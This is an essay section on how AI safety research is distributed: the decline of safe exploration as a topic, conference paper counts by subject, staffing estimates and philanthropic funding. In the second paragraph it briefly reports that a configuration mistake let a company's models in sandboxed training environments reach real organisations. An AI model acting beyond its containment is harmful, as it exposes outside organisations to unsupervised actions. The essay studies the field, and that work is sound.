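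Safe exploration faded as a subject even though researchers kept working on it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the kind of risk they address. Unsafe exploration came fifth of eight, ahead of adversarial attacks, and safe reinforcement learning formed one of four clusters in a map of the papers' vocabulary. Most of these studies used simulations, and tests on physical robots were fairly rare. The review probably overstates the amount of work in the field a little, because its search terms were variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", and people who work on safe reinforcement learning use "safe" in their titles. The search ended in November 2023.

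The most likely reason safe exploration is missing from the lists is the rise of language models. They learn first from existing text, so that stage of training involves no actions that could break anything. When they later practise programming, engineers run them in sealed-off environments, which is a form of simulated exploration. A model that has read about tigers also needs fewer dangerous experiments, so the problem does not meet the 2021 test of getting worse as models become more capable. The sealed-off environments can fail, though, as Anthropic found when a configuration mistake let its models reach real organisations.

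Some of the earlier methods were applied directly to language models. In 2023 a group at Peking University trained language models under a constraint like the one above, with helpfulness as the reward and harmfulness as the cost. The filesystem that lets users reject a coding agent's changes follows the older idea of exploring only where recovery is possible. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) applied the 2016 problems to programs that improve by random mutation. It suggests that safe exploration may be impossible without some human oversight, and that it therefore depends on progress in scalable oversight.

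Raji and Dobbe would object that exploration already happens outside the laboratory, since self-driving car companies advertise that they refine their software with data from cars on public roads. The public therefore bears some of the risk of a system that is still learning, although gathering data from ordinary driving is different from trying risky manoeuvres to see what happens. Safe exploration is a research program in robotics and control, though the evidence for this is strongest up to 2023. For language models, it has become part of work on contained environments and limits on agents.

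### Counting papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives the most detailed recent count by subject. It used a language model to classify, from their titles and abstracts, all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to the summer of 2026. The model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. The share of accepted papers in that category rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026.

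| Subject | Papers, 2019 to 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find faults) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven other subjects | 267 | 11% |

The full version has no row for safe exploration or side effects, and papers on ordinary distributional shift probably fell into a separate class for truthfulness and reliability. The count also leaves out preprints, workshop papers and company reports, which matters a great deal for newer subjects. It includes nine papers on control over eight years, while *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by the consultancy Arb Research, lists 22 pieces of work on control for 2025 alone.

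Totals depend even more on the definition. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counted about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023. The conference count found 215 for 2019 to 2023, partly because those conferences accepted only 22,661 papers on all subjects in those years. Safety made up about 2 per cent of AI research in ETO's count and about 1 per cent in the conference count. ETO chose a very broad definition and acknowledges that there is no accepted standard for what belongs in the field. Its newer figures, in *AI safety*, show output growing by 365 per cent in China and 66 per cent in the United States between 2019 and 2024, but do not divide the articles by problem.

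### Counting people and money

Headcounts are even rougher. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 survey, assigned each group one main problem. It listed Steinhardt's Berkeley laboratory, with nine doctoral students and postdocs, under distribution shift, and OpenAI's 30 alignment researchers under scalable oversight. A single label leaves out a lot of a group's work; Steinhardt's students, for example, were also working on interpretability and forecasting.

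For 2025, the Arb review estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on what it calls iterative alignment, the routine training that companies use to improve their models' behaviour. It lists 18 publications for this work, compared with 44 for research on sparse autoencoders and similar methods. Judging by papers would therefore miss the largest group of people in the field, most of whom work inside companies and publish little. The staff estimates are rough. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the website that goes with the review, puts the number of staff working on weak-to-strong generalisation between 2 and 20. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and a reader from one of the organisations covered found that the titles of the three works listed for that organisation were invented.

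Money is the hardest of the three to trace. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call gives a total of $40 million for 21 areas and marks some as favourites, including four of the five on adversarial testing, but it does not give an amount for each area. Companies do not publish their safety spending by problem. Acknowledgements in papers are an indirect measure, since they show who paid for some of the work but not how much. In the conference count, 120 papers credit Open Philanthropy, and ten credit the next most frequent philanthropic funder.

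This makes it hard to judge a list by whether researchers later worked on its problems. Open Philanthropy told applicants that it would favour the 21 areas, and admitted that they were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Karnofsky had said in 2016 that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" showed what Open Philanthropy most wanted to fund, and in 2021 Steinhardt wrote part of its call for proposals. Later lists also draw on earlier ones. The 2025 Singapore document used lists from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Hendrycks, among others, so a problem that appears in all of them was not chosen independently each time.

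Direct funding explains only part of the growth in safety papers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 that could be checked had one, although the search misses some links. Researchers without such a link may still have taken their problems from the lists, or from benchmarks that funded groups built. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave interpretability a single line in 2016, and it has since become the largest subject. Its growth was not independent of the paper's authors, because Olah had already begun the work and Amodei later ran a company that paid for a great deal of it.
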